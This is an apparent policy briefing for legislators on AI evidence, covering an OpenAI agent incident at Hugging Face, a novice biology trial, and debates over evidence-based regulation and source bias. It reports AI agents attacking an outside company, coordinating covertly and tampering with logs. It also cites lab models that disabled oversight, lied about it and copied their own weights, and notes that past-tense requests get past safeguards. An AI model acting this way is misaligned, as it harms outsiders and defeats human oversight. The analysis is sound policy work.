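METR and Redwood published their review on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. The agents began the activity that led to the breach in May, and OpenAI responded after 13 July, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account for both. OpenAI admitted that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals it received. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents departed from them.

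On 15 September seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to its leaders asking for legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. According to MeriTalk, they cited the independent review's finding that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. They also noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack for about a week and argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

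The letter came about nine weeks after the peak of the attack and 20 days after the review. Faster evidence would probably not have produced a law that autumn, because the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. Peer-reviewed research on the attack could not have arrived in time. A paper submitted to a journal on the day of the August reports would appear in mid-March 2027 at the median speed that Manganaro found.

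### A biology trial overtaken by new models

Many people fear that AI could help beginners make biological weapons. Most tests of this use written questions, which don't show whether a beginner could do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest trial of AI help for novices in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of such work. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to frontier models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

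Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

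Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial does not show that AI had no effect. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from a success rate with AI that is about a quarter of the rate without it to one that is 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

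The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely. Their summary, that AI gave a modest benefit but did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures, is reasonable if legislators remember how wide these ranges are.

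The preprint appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. Participants had received new models even during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, when only a few days remained. By February, all three companies whose models were in the trial (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had released newer ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes in biology and people are getting better at using AI.

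Despite the delay, the study produced two results that a developer's written tests before release would not have shown. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Both groups of participants also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work with cells teaches more than reading about it.

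### What speed costs

A company can publish quickly because it holds the data and needs no one else's approval. For the same reasons, it can leave out what it would rather not discuss. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the attack. That may be true, but an outsider would have to run the models with those guardrails to check.

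Adding reviewers does not solve this problem if they all depend on the same disclosures. By 27 July, six days after OpenAI's first statement, hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). They could judge whether its advice was practical, but METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings from the agents' records. Three people with access could discover more about facts that only OpenAI held than hundreds of reviewers without access.

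Peer reviewers would have the same difficulty. They can spot a weak comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, but they cannot inspect logs that a company has not released. Review is more useful for studies like the biology trial, where Hong and colleagues describe the method in enough detail for a specialist to question it. Legislators will therefore gain more by waiting for peer review of an experiment than of an account of an incident.

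To get both speed and depth, METR has proposed narrow investigations to establish the basic facts for the public, followed by longer ones to look for the causes, according to The Decoder. For the second stage, independent researchers would need to run the models, read complete records and interview staff. They might also need to remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Legislators could use the first report to decide whether to hold a hearing and the second to decide what a law should require. But few companies are likely to offer the access needed for the second stage unless a law obliges them to.

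### Which findings last

Capability scores go out of date fastest, especially low ones. If a test shows that a model cannot do something dangerous, the result may no longer hold for the next model. A test that shows a model can do it remains good evidence for longer, since later models are usually at least as capable, although better safeguards may stop the public from using the ability. The July attack showed that AI agents could escape a test environment and break into another company, and this will remain true whatever later models can do. The finding that AI did not significantly help novices in a laboratory in 2025 needs to be checked again with each generation of models.

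That trial's method will stay relevant longer than its result. Another team could repeat the same tasks with current models, and the original participants who worked without AI would still provide a useful comparison. Their results also showed how hard the work is for beginners, which depends little on which model is newest. A repeat trial would need far more people, because researchers now know how few succeed.

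Research on how people and companies respond to rules should also age slowly. If a government required safety audits only for developers above a certain size, researchers could compare firms just above and just below the threshold, before and after the rule took effect, to estimate whether audits change what firms do. The answer would depend more on the firms' incentives than on the capabilities of their latest models. A major change in the industry could make the findings outdated, but that probably wouldn't happen within seven weeks.

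Studies of older industries can help with the problem the ten House members raised. Airlines and hospitals have also had to decide who reports accidents, who investigates them and how to protect staff who admit mistakes, and researchers have studied their arrangements for decades. Legislators can use that work without waiting for anyone to test a new model, but they still have to check where the comparison with AI fails. For example, air accident investigators can usually trust a flight recorder, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

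## Theory, practical use and how much proof to require

Legislators and their staff want to know what works, and UK parliamentary staff told Maisuria they found theoretical papers hard to use for this reason. But researchers have few findings about which policies reduce the risks of frontier AI. Legislators therefore have to decide how far to rely on theory and how much proof to require before they act.

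### Why there are few findings on what works

To find out whether a policy works, researchers compare what happens with it and without it. They cannot do this for the gravest frontier risks, because those harms have not occurred. Years without a disaster are only weak evidence that a policy works. Suppose a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year and a law halved that chance. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it. A good record can even mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the fatal tenth.

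Most of the policies are also new. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and the code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with it followed in 2025. California also enacted SB 53 in 2025, requiring developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how such laws would affect companies' practices or the risks.

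There is little more evidence on voluntary measures. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them, and there is no standard audit. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some better than others.

Researchers have practical findings about individual models. Developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data. Users can get past some safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. When researchers trained models to sound warmer, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, though scores on standard tests stayed about the same. These results would help a regulator write technical guidance. But the research on filtering doesn't show that a law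 requiring filtering would prevent an attack, because that would also depend on whether developers complied, whether attackers could use another model and whether they could obtain the materials.

### One claim from argument to incident

Theory can help where there are no such findings, but only to a limited extent. One example is the claim that capable AI agents may act outside the scope people give them.

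Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, all raised concerns about people losing control of machines. In the modern argument, developers train a system towards a measurable target that captures only part of what they want, so the system may learn to pursue something slightly different. If it is also good at planning, it may take unauthorised steps to reach its goal, such as preventing people from shutting it down.

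Researchers can use the theoretical argument about loss of control to decide what to look for. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for it: the system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them against people's intentions, and its surroundings give it the opportunity. But the argument alone is not enough to predict how often agents will exceed their instructions or how much damage they will do. Some experts also reject its premises because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

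*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends the use of theory by pointing out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. However, physicists can base that prediction on well-tested laws, whereas AI researchers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. A legislator with only a theoretical argument for a danger could reasonably treat it as possible and fund research and government staff who can test models. Both a ban and a decision to ignore the problem would need stronger support.

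Researchers then looked for the behaviour in laboratories. In one experiment, they trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Experiments with language models gave more worrying results. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In the same study, a model found files presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and copied them to new servers.

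These experiments showed that AI systems can act in this way, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. The researchers had created situations that made the behaviour more likely, and a model told to succeed at all costs has arguably received permission to break other rules. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found that models that behaved this way typically failed in basic ways or were caught. They also found that agents lost track of long tasks, and concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. A legislator who read this in February 2026 could reasonably have required developers to test for the behaviour and report incidents, while postponing stricter limits until there was evidence from outside the laboratory.

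That evidence came within months, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts, notes that no human directed the agents' individual steps. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). His claim needs some qualification because the attack began during a test, but Hugging Face was a real company that had not agreed to take part.

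Whether the attack counts as loss of control depends on the definition. In the February report, Bengio and colleagues used the term only for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and OpenAI did regain control. The UN panel's definition fits the attack much better, since it covers any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If a witness tells a committee that loss of control has already happened, members should ask which definition the witness means.

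The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons from the attack, and they call for different laws. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which a legislature could address by requiring developers to isolate and monitor agents during tests. The panel is more concerned that current training can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. If the panel is right, more capable agents might also learn to plan around the new safeguards.

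After the attack, a legislator could reasonably accept that agents sometimes exceed their scope and harm outsiders. This is enough to justify rules on containment and incident reporting, including for models that developers use only internally. It does not establish that a catastrophe is likely, and the panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, the panel had written in its preliminary report in July that there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would follow instructions. A legislator should read this as a warning about uncertainty rather than a forecast of disaster.

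### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Specialists disagree about how much evidence legislators should wait for. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policy only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard can prevent people from gathering the evidence they need.

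Companies have little incentive to publish evidence that might embarrass them. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can usually spot a language model that insults a group of people, but they have more trouble detecting subtle prejudice in the words it associates with them. A legislature that acts only on existing evidence may therefore neglect risks that companies keep quiet about or that are difficult to study.

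Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. They print three statements with the subjects removed and ask readers to guess which concern AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047. The statements sound alike, but this does not show that the evidence was equally strong in each case. By 1965 large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The warnings in the past examples also all turned out to be right, so a fairer test would include false alarms.

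Ozone depletion is a better parallel for frontier AI than tobacco is. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and their theory was useful because it led people to look for the damage and helped them decide what to measure.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation to decide how much proof a rule needs. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, and process regulation governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce information.

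They propose 15 such measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their frontier systems and document their risk assessments, security measures and shutdown procedures. Outside assessors would check the risks. The proposals also include incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and labels on AI-generated content. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of the measures fully and five partly, while the UK and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute.

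Casper and colleagues proposed letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which would make it easier to show that a company had taken fewer precautions than others. No jurisdiction had adopted the proposal. They want documentation to be compulsory because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. Under voluntary rules, a company can protect itself by recording as little as possible.

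Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that major companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. This is less convincing for smaller firms, and assessing one's own models is easier than opening them to outsiders. They also call the harm from unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, but do not estimate it. The second objection is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue more convincingly that if this happens, it will be because the new information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

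Documents are useful only if they are accurate and someone competent reads them. Since agents can alter company logs, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, outside assessors would need access to the systems as well as the documents.

### How Bommasani and co-authors would produce evidence

In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including the three leaders of California's working group, made a fuller case for evidence-based AI policy. They acknowledged that industries had used the idea to justify inaction, and wrote that policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is limited.

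Bommasani and his co-authors point out that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, whereas economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. Health specialists have formal systems for rating how much to trust a finding, but AI specialists have only begun to develop them. Bommasani's group therefore wants policymakers to help specialists work out where they agree and which questions remain open.

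They also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology such as search engines. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices measured this, but the MIT classroom exercise cited in California could not. Marginal risk is harder to apply to agents that act on their own, because they could do things a search engine cannot, such as break into a company.

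To produce more evidence, Bommasani and his co-authors recommend:

- **Testing before release:** Developers should test their models and work with trusted outsiders. Both should disclose the conditions, such as who paid the testers, how much access they had and whether they could publish unfavourable results.
- **Disclosure:** Major companies should have to tell governments and the public more about their safety practices and test results.
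- **Monitoring after release:** Governments should collect reports of harm, as the US cybersecurity agency does for cyberattacks. They first need to settle what counts as an incident and who must report it.
- **Protection for independent researchers:** Researchers often have to break a model's safeguards to test them, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. The law should protect those who follow agreed rules and report problems responsibly. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates asked for such protection.

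Some measures are worthwhile even if AI adds little to a danger. Better cybersecurity also protects against human hackers, and controls on suppliers of biological materials would hinder attackers who don't use AI. A legislator can support these measures without settling the dispute over how much risk AI adds.

Bommasani and his co-authors also suggest that legislatures agree in advance which evidence will lead to which response. For example, a law might require a developer to restrict access to a model if independent testers find that it lets novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. Legislators who disagree about whether any model will ever do this could still vote for the same rule. But they would have to agree on the test, and a developer might dispute the result.

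The two groups now agree on most evidence-gathering measures. They still disagree mainly about how much proof to require for rules that limit what developers may build or release. The three frontier AI bills in the US Congress contain both kinds of measure. A legislator could support their testing requirements now but want to make the power to block a model depend on a specific test result.

### Speculative risks and measured harms

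Other critics think policymakers already pay too much attention to harms nobody has observed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that probabilities of catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 complained of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks. Casper and colleagues quote all of them as part of a broad movement for evidence-based AI policy.

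Part of the concern is that legislators and regulators have limited time, and work on a possible catastrophe may leave them less for people whom AI is already harming. Company frameworks give this some support. Bengio and colleagues found that most cover weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, while only a minority cover large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the first International AI Safety Report had found clear evidence of harm from bias and AI-generated abuse images, but only growing, uncertain evidence on loss of control.

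This shows where companies put their effort, but it doesn't show that legislatures have neglected measured harms as a result. A researcher could test that by counting bills and hours of hearings on each subject before and after catastrophic risk became prominent. The California committee, at least, examined both automated decision systems and frontier models in the same hearing.

Many evidence-gathering rules help with both kinds of harm. A reporting system can record abusive images as well as attacks by AI agents, and researchers with legal protection can test for bias as well as for dangerous abilities. A person can therefore distrust estimates of catastrophe and still support these rules, as Narayanan did when he co-wrote with Bommasani in 2025.

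Requiring more proof would not necessarily help victims of measured harms either. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, opposed action on AI discrimination because he saw no "massive evidence" that it was a problem. People can therefore cite a lack of evidence to oppose rules on bias as well as rules on catastrophe.

### When to act and when to wait

A simple inequality makes the choice easier to examine. A legislature should act now if

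*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm without the policy, *H* is the size of the harm, *s* is the share of the expected harm that the policy would prevent, and *C* is the policy's cost. The cost should include benefits of AI that people would lose and any damage the policy might do.

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that a harm would cost $500 billion and has a 2% chance of occurring over the next ten years, and that a law would prevent 20% of the expected harm and cost $1 billion. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $500 billion × 0.2, or $2 billion, so the legislature should pass the law.

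The law breaks even at a probability of 1%, so legislators only need to judge whether the true figure is above 1%, not whether it is 2% or 5%. But if the law would prevent only 5% of the harm, the break-even probability rises to 4%, and the legislature should reject it. Evidence on whether a policy works can therefore matter as much as evidence on the danger. Much of the public argument about frontier AI concerns *p*, although *s* may be just as uncertain.

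Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *p*. The objection is serious because specialists and forecasters overestimated novices' success in the biology trial about fivefold. If the 2% figure is too high by the same factor, *p* is only 0.4% and the law is not worth its cost. But legislators still have to decide, even if they refuse to estimate *p*. If they accept the other numbers and reject the law, they are acting as if *p* were below 1%.

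The inequality also works badly for extinction. If *H* is large enough, even a tiny probability can justify almost any cost, so anyone can win the argument by imagining a terrible enough disaster. Legislators should therefore ask what evidence supports *p* and *s*, and whether the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

A legislature can act now, never act, or wait for better evidence. When the UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Whether this is good advice depends partly on what governments would learn by waiting and how much protection they would lose.

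Suppose the 2% reflects a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case the harm has a 10% chance of occurring, and an 80% chance that there is no danger. If the danger is real, the law has an expected benefit of $10 billion and still costs $1 billion. In two years, researchers will know which is true. Waiting would let the legislature avoid passing an unnecessary law, but some of the harm that the law could have prevented might occur in the meantime.

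The table compares the choices. "Imperfect evidence" means that researchers detect a real danger 70% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. The law costs the same whether the legislature passes it now or later, but repealing it after two years limits the cost to $0.2 billion.

| Choice | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|
| Pass the law now and keep it | $1.00 billion |
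| Wait for conclusive evidence, losing 10% of the protection | $1.60 billion |
| Wait for conclusive evidence, losing 50% of the protection | $0.80 billion |
| Wait for imperfect evidence, losing 10% of the protection | $1.04 billion |
| Pass the law now and repeal it if conclusive evidence shows no danger | $1.64 billion |

If waiting would produce conclusive evidence, it is better than passing a permanent law as long as the delay loses less than 40% of the protection. Waiting saves an expected $0.8 billion, because the law costs $1 billion and has an 80% chance of being unnecessary. Losing 40% of the $2 billion benefit would cancel out that saving. If waiting would produce only imperfect evidence, it has almost no advantage even when the delay loses just 10% of the protection.

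Passing the law now and repealing it if necessary gives the best result in the table by a small margin. But legislatures do not always repeal laws that have failed, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. An expiry date would force legislators to review the evidence again and vote on whether to keep the law.

The table also gives a value for rules that produce evidence. If a legislature has decided to wait, and waiting would lose 10% of the protection, conclusive evidence is worth $0.56 billion more to it than imperfect evidence. A reporting or testing rule that made the evidence conclusive would be worth passing if it cost less than that. If nobody produces new evidence, the legislature will face the same decision in two years, with less time to prevent the harm.

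## Interests and bias in each kind of source

Rules on testing and reporting would give legislators more evidence, but the people producing it would still have interests. A source is biased if its mistakes and omissions tend to favour one side, which can happen even when every sentence is true. Researchers choose which questions to study, work with the data they can get, and decide which results to publish and how to describe them. Funders may influence any of these steps.

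### Regulatory capture and information capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms may welcome regulation because it keeps new competitors out. Researchers call this regulatory capture, and many now also use the term when an industry obtains rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it only when industry influence causes a policy that harms the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good law does not count.

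The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and heard 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

Information capture is influence gained by controlling what decision-makers know. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term in 2010 for firms overloading a regulator with more technical material than it can check. Wei and colleagues also include setting the agenda and withholding or selecting information. The experts they interviewed mentioned agenda-setting most often (15 interviews), followed by lobbying and other advocacy (13), influence over academia (10) and selective release of information (9). Overload came up in only one interview. Wei and colleagues showed the experts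 a list of possible methods and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The counts therefore reflect the concerns of outside experts and don't measure how often companies use each method.

Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed rules that might hold back competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the opposite warning, that legislators in a hurry to protect the public may make capture more likely. Legislators who know little about a technology ask for help from the companies that dominate it, which have an interest in the answer. Both concerns can apply to the same company. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, since this costs them nothing but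 forces competitors to catch up.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances of 27 methods, such as lobbying and hiring former officials. The result depends heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, choosing exactly the same methods for 21 articles and no methods in common for 35, before they discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

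The list compiled by Birhane and colleagues is more useful as a guide to the arguments legislators are likely to hear than as evidence of influence on policy, which they do not claim to have measured. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Companies have an obvious interest in making these arguments, but some rules do stifle innovation, so a legislator still has to ask for evidence about the rule in question.

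Campaigners often use counts of meetings as evidence of industry influence. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. The figure comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It covers the Commission, which proposes EU laws, but not the European Parliament, which votes on them. For the UK, Birhane and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by the news outlet Democracy for Sale into technology companies' influence over Labour.

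Readers can check a figure for UK ministers' meetings with companies against the lists of meetings that government departments publish. The count may cover one minister or the whole government, and meetings on any subject or only those on AI. A round table with ten companies could count as one meeting or ten. Even an accurate figure shows only who had access to a minister, not what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

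### Companies

Companies strongly influence which AI risks other researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading US universities. From January 2020 to March 2025, the universities published 795 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI and the companies published 383. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

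In generative AI research as a whole, the companies also had more citations per paper than the universities, about 78 compared with about 22. Strauss and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing the credit for joint papers, so that if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received half. The citations are by other researchers, so they do not show what legislators read, but a study that many researchers build on is likely to reach legislators eventually.

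The companies' safety research increasingly focused on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once people use the models, such as persuasion, misinformation, false answers, and errors in medicine or finance. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that studies the harm its product does may lose customers or help people sue it. This is plausible, but the figure for universities was only 6%, and they have no commercial chatbot to protect. Lack of data probably explains more of the universities' result, because companies hold the records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss papers that used other terms.

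The companies do a good deal of safety research, but little of it concerns the everyday use of their products. Safety made up 15 or 18% of the companies' papers, compared with 12 or 13% of the universities', depending on how Strauss and colleagues counted. The total they report, 9,439 papers, equals the sum of their figures for all generative AI papers and for safety papers, so they must have either counted the safety papers twice or left them out of the row labelled "all".

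*Brainrot* (2026) similarly argues that corporate initiatives and technical papers help decide which risks get priority, while addiction and the loss of skills get too little attention. Like most papers of this kind, it makes the case for its own subject. Strauss and colleagues, who belong to the AI Disclosures Project, also have a policy aim. They recommend giving outside researchers access to data on models in use, but their counts are useful even to someone who rejects that recommendation.

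A company also chooses which of its results to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, points out that companies' own researchers have no obligation to share their work. Suppose a company runs 20 sound studies of whether its chatbot harms users, and five of them find harm. If it publishes 12 of the reassuring studies and one of the worrying ones, readers will think that one study in 13 found harm, when the true figure is one in four. Peer review would not reveal the problem, because each published study is sound. A public register that listed each study before it began would at least show how many results were missing.

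Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave examples of companies releasing information selectively. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models, and companies publicise responsible uses of AI to suggest there is less need for regulation. Companies can also choose the terms of a debate. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. A company has a much larger advantage when a committee asks which test score should trigger a restriction than when it asks who should pay if an AI agent breaks into another firm.

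A company's evidence is more believable when it goes against the company's interests. OpenAI had a strong reason not to announce that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the admission is believable. Its claim that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack is less believable, because it suited the company. Warnings about danger require similar care, because they may drive customers away but can also make a company's products sound powerful or support rules that would hurt its rivals.

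### Think tanks and campaign groups

Think tanks depend on donors, and three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought industry could influence them much as it influences universities. The former congressional staffer noted that companies can support people who already share their views. A think tank may therefore be truthful when it says no donor altered its report. But if companies fund only the think tanks that oppose a law, those think tanks can afford more analysts, publish more reports and send more people to meet legislators.

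The same applies to charitable foundations. The Omidyar Network helped fund Strauss and colleagues' study. Birhane's laboratory receives support from the AI Collaborative of the Omidyar Group and from Luminate, a foundation that also originated in the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Both studies criticise the power of AI companies. Both also disclose their funding, which is no reason to reject either of them. But funding from the same fortune may help explain why both groups were studying corporate power, so a legislator should not treat their warnings as entirely independent.

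Disclosure is useful only if it is specific. Wei and colleagues report that gifts from supporters of RAND, the large US research organisation where they did their study, paid for the work, but they do not name the donors. US charities generally do not have to name their donors publicly. House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not donations from companies. A member who hears from a think tank can ask who paid for the work, how much of the think tank's income comes from that donor and whether the donor saw a draft. The member can also ask whether the think tank has ever published a conclusion that a major donor disliked.

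Campaign groups also need to show supporters that they are succeeding. ControlAI's signature count, for example, is useful for both persuading politicians and raising money. Groups that warn about catastrophe may find it easier to raise money when people are frightened, and groups that oppose regulation may do better when businesses fear new rules. These incentives don't show that a group is insincere, since people usually join a campaign because they already believe in it.

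### Universities

Companies fund doctoral programmes and joint research grants, and some academics work for a company while publishing under their university's name. A legislator who sees "professor" on a witness list may not realise that Google also pays the witness a salary. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the rules on disclosing industry funding in technology research as lenient, so the witness's papers may not disclose this either.

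Even researchers who study the harms of AI have such links. Technology companies have been major sponsors of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where Birhane and colleagues presented their paper. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about meeting a small group there who were very critical of corporate influence, and learning that a large percentage of them had at some point been affiliated with DeepMind. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that few specialists have no connection with the companies. A former employee may, however, be a better-informed critic than someone who has never worked in the industry.

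Academics also depend on companies' models and computers. Few universities can afford to train a large model, so researchers either study one that a company provides or work on something smaller. An interviewee from a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that this leads to research useful to whoever owns the computers. This dependence may also make academics more cautious, since a company that dislikes their results could refuse to work with them again. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and measuring it would be difficult because studies that researchers decided not to attempt leave no record.

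Universities have interests unrelated to industry money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists higher education among the established groups whose economic interests AI may threaten, along with lawyers, the media and health care. A professor who tells a committee that AI cannot replace university teaching may be right, but is also defending their own job. Academics who study AI risks have an incentive to overstate them, because alarming results can attract attention and grants.

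Some academics also campaign openly. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency and recommend protests, lawsuits and public campaigns. They also report how often the people labelling their articles disagreed, which makes their figures look less certain. A legislator can therefore judge their data separately from their recommendations, which is much harder when a source conceals its methods.

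### Governments

Government institutes do not sell AI, but ministers decide what the institutes study. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre continued to work on weapons and cybersecurity, but it also had to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

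Strauss and colleagues found that, among the institutions they studied, only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. If government institutes also stop studying bias, a committee concerned with discrimination will depend mainly on universities, which have the least access to unreleased models. The problem could persist even if there were no recent government tests for it. Legislators can ask an institute which subjects it has stopped studying and whether scientists or ministers made the decision.

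Governments also disagree about what counts as good evidence. In 2021 President Biden issued a memorandum telling federal agencies to base decisions on the best available science and data. President Trump withdrew it in January 2025, and in May he ordered agencies to use science that is reproducible and transparent. Both instructions sound neutral, but their effect depends on how officials apply them. Outsiders usually cannot reproduce a test of an unreleased model, so an official who wanted to ignore such tests could cite Trump's order.

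A government that wants investment from AI companies has a reason to play down risks, and officials may have personal interests too. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry in their 100 articles. In four of them (two in the United States and two in the UK), the official still owned part of a company while in office. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that legislators should also consider a regulator's own incentives. An agency that wants a larger budget may exaggerate a danger, while one that failed to prevent an incident may describe it as minor.

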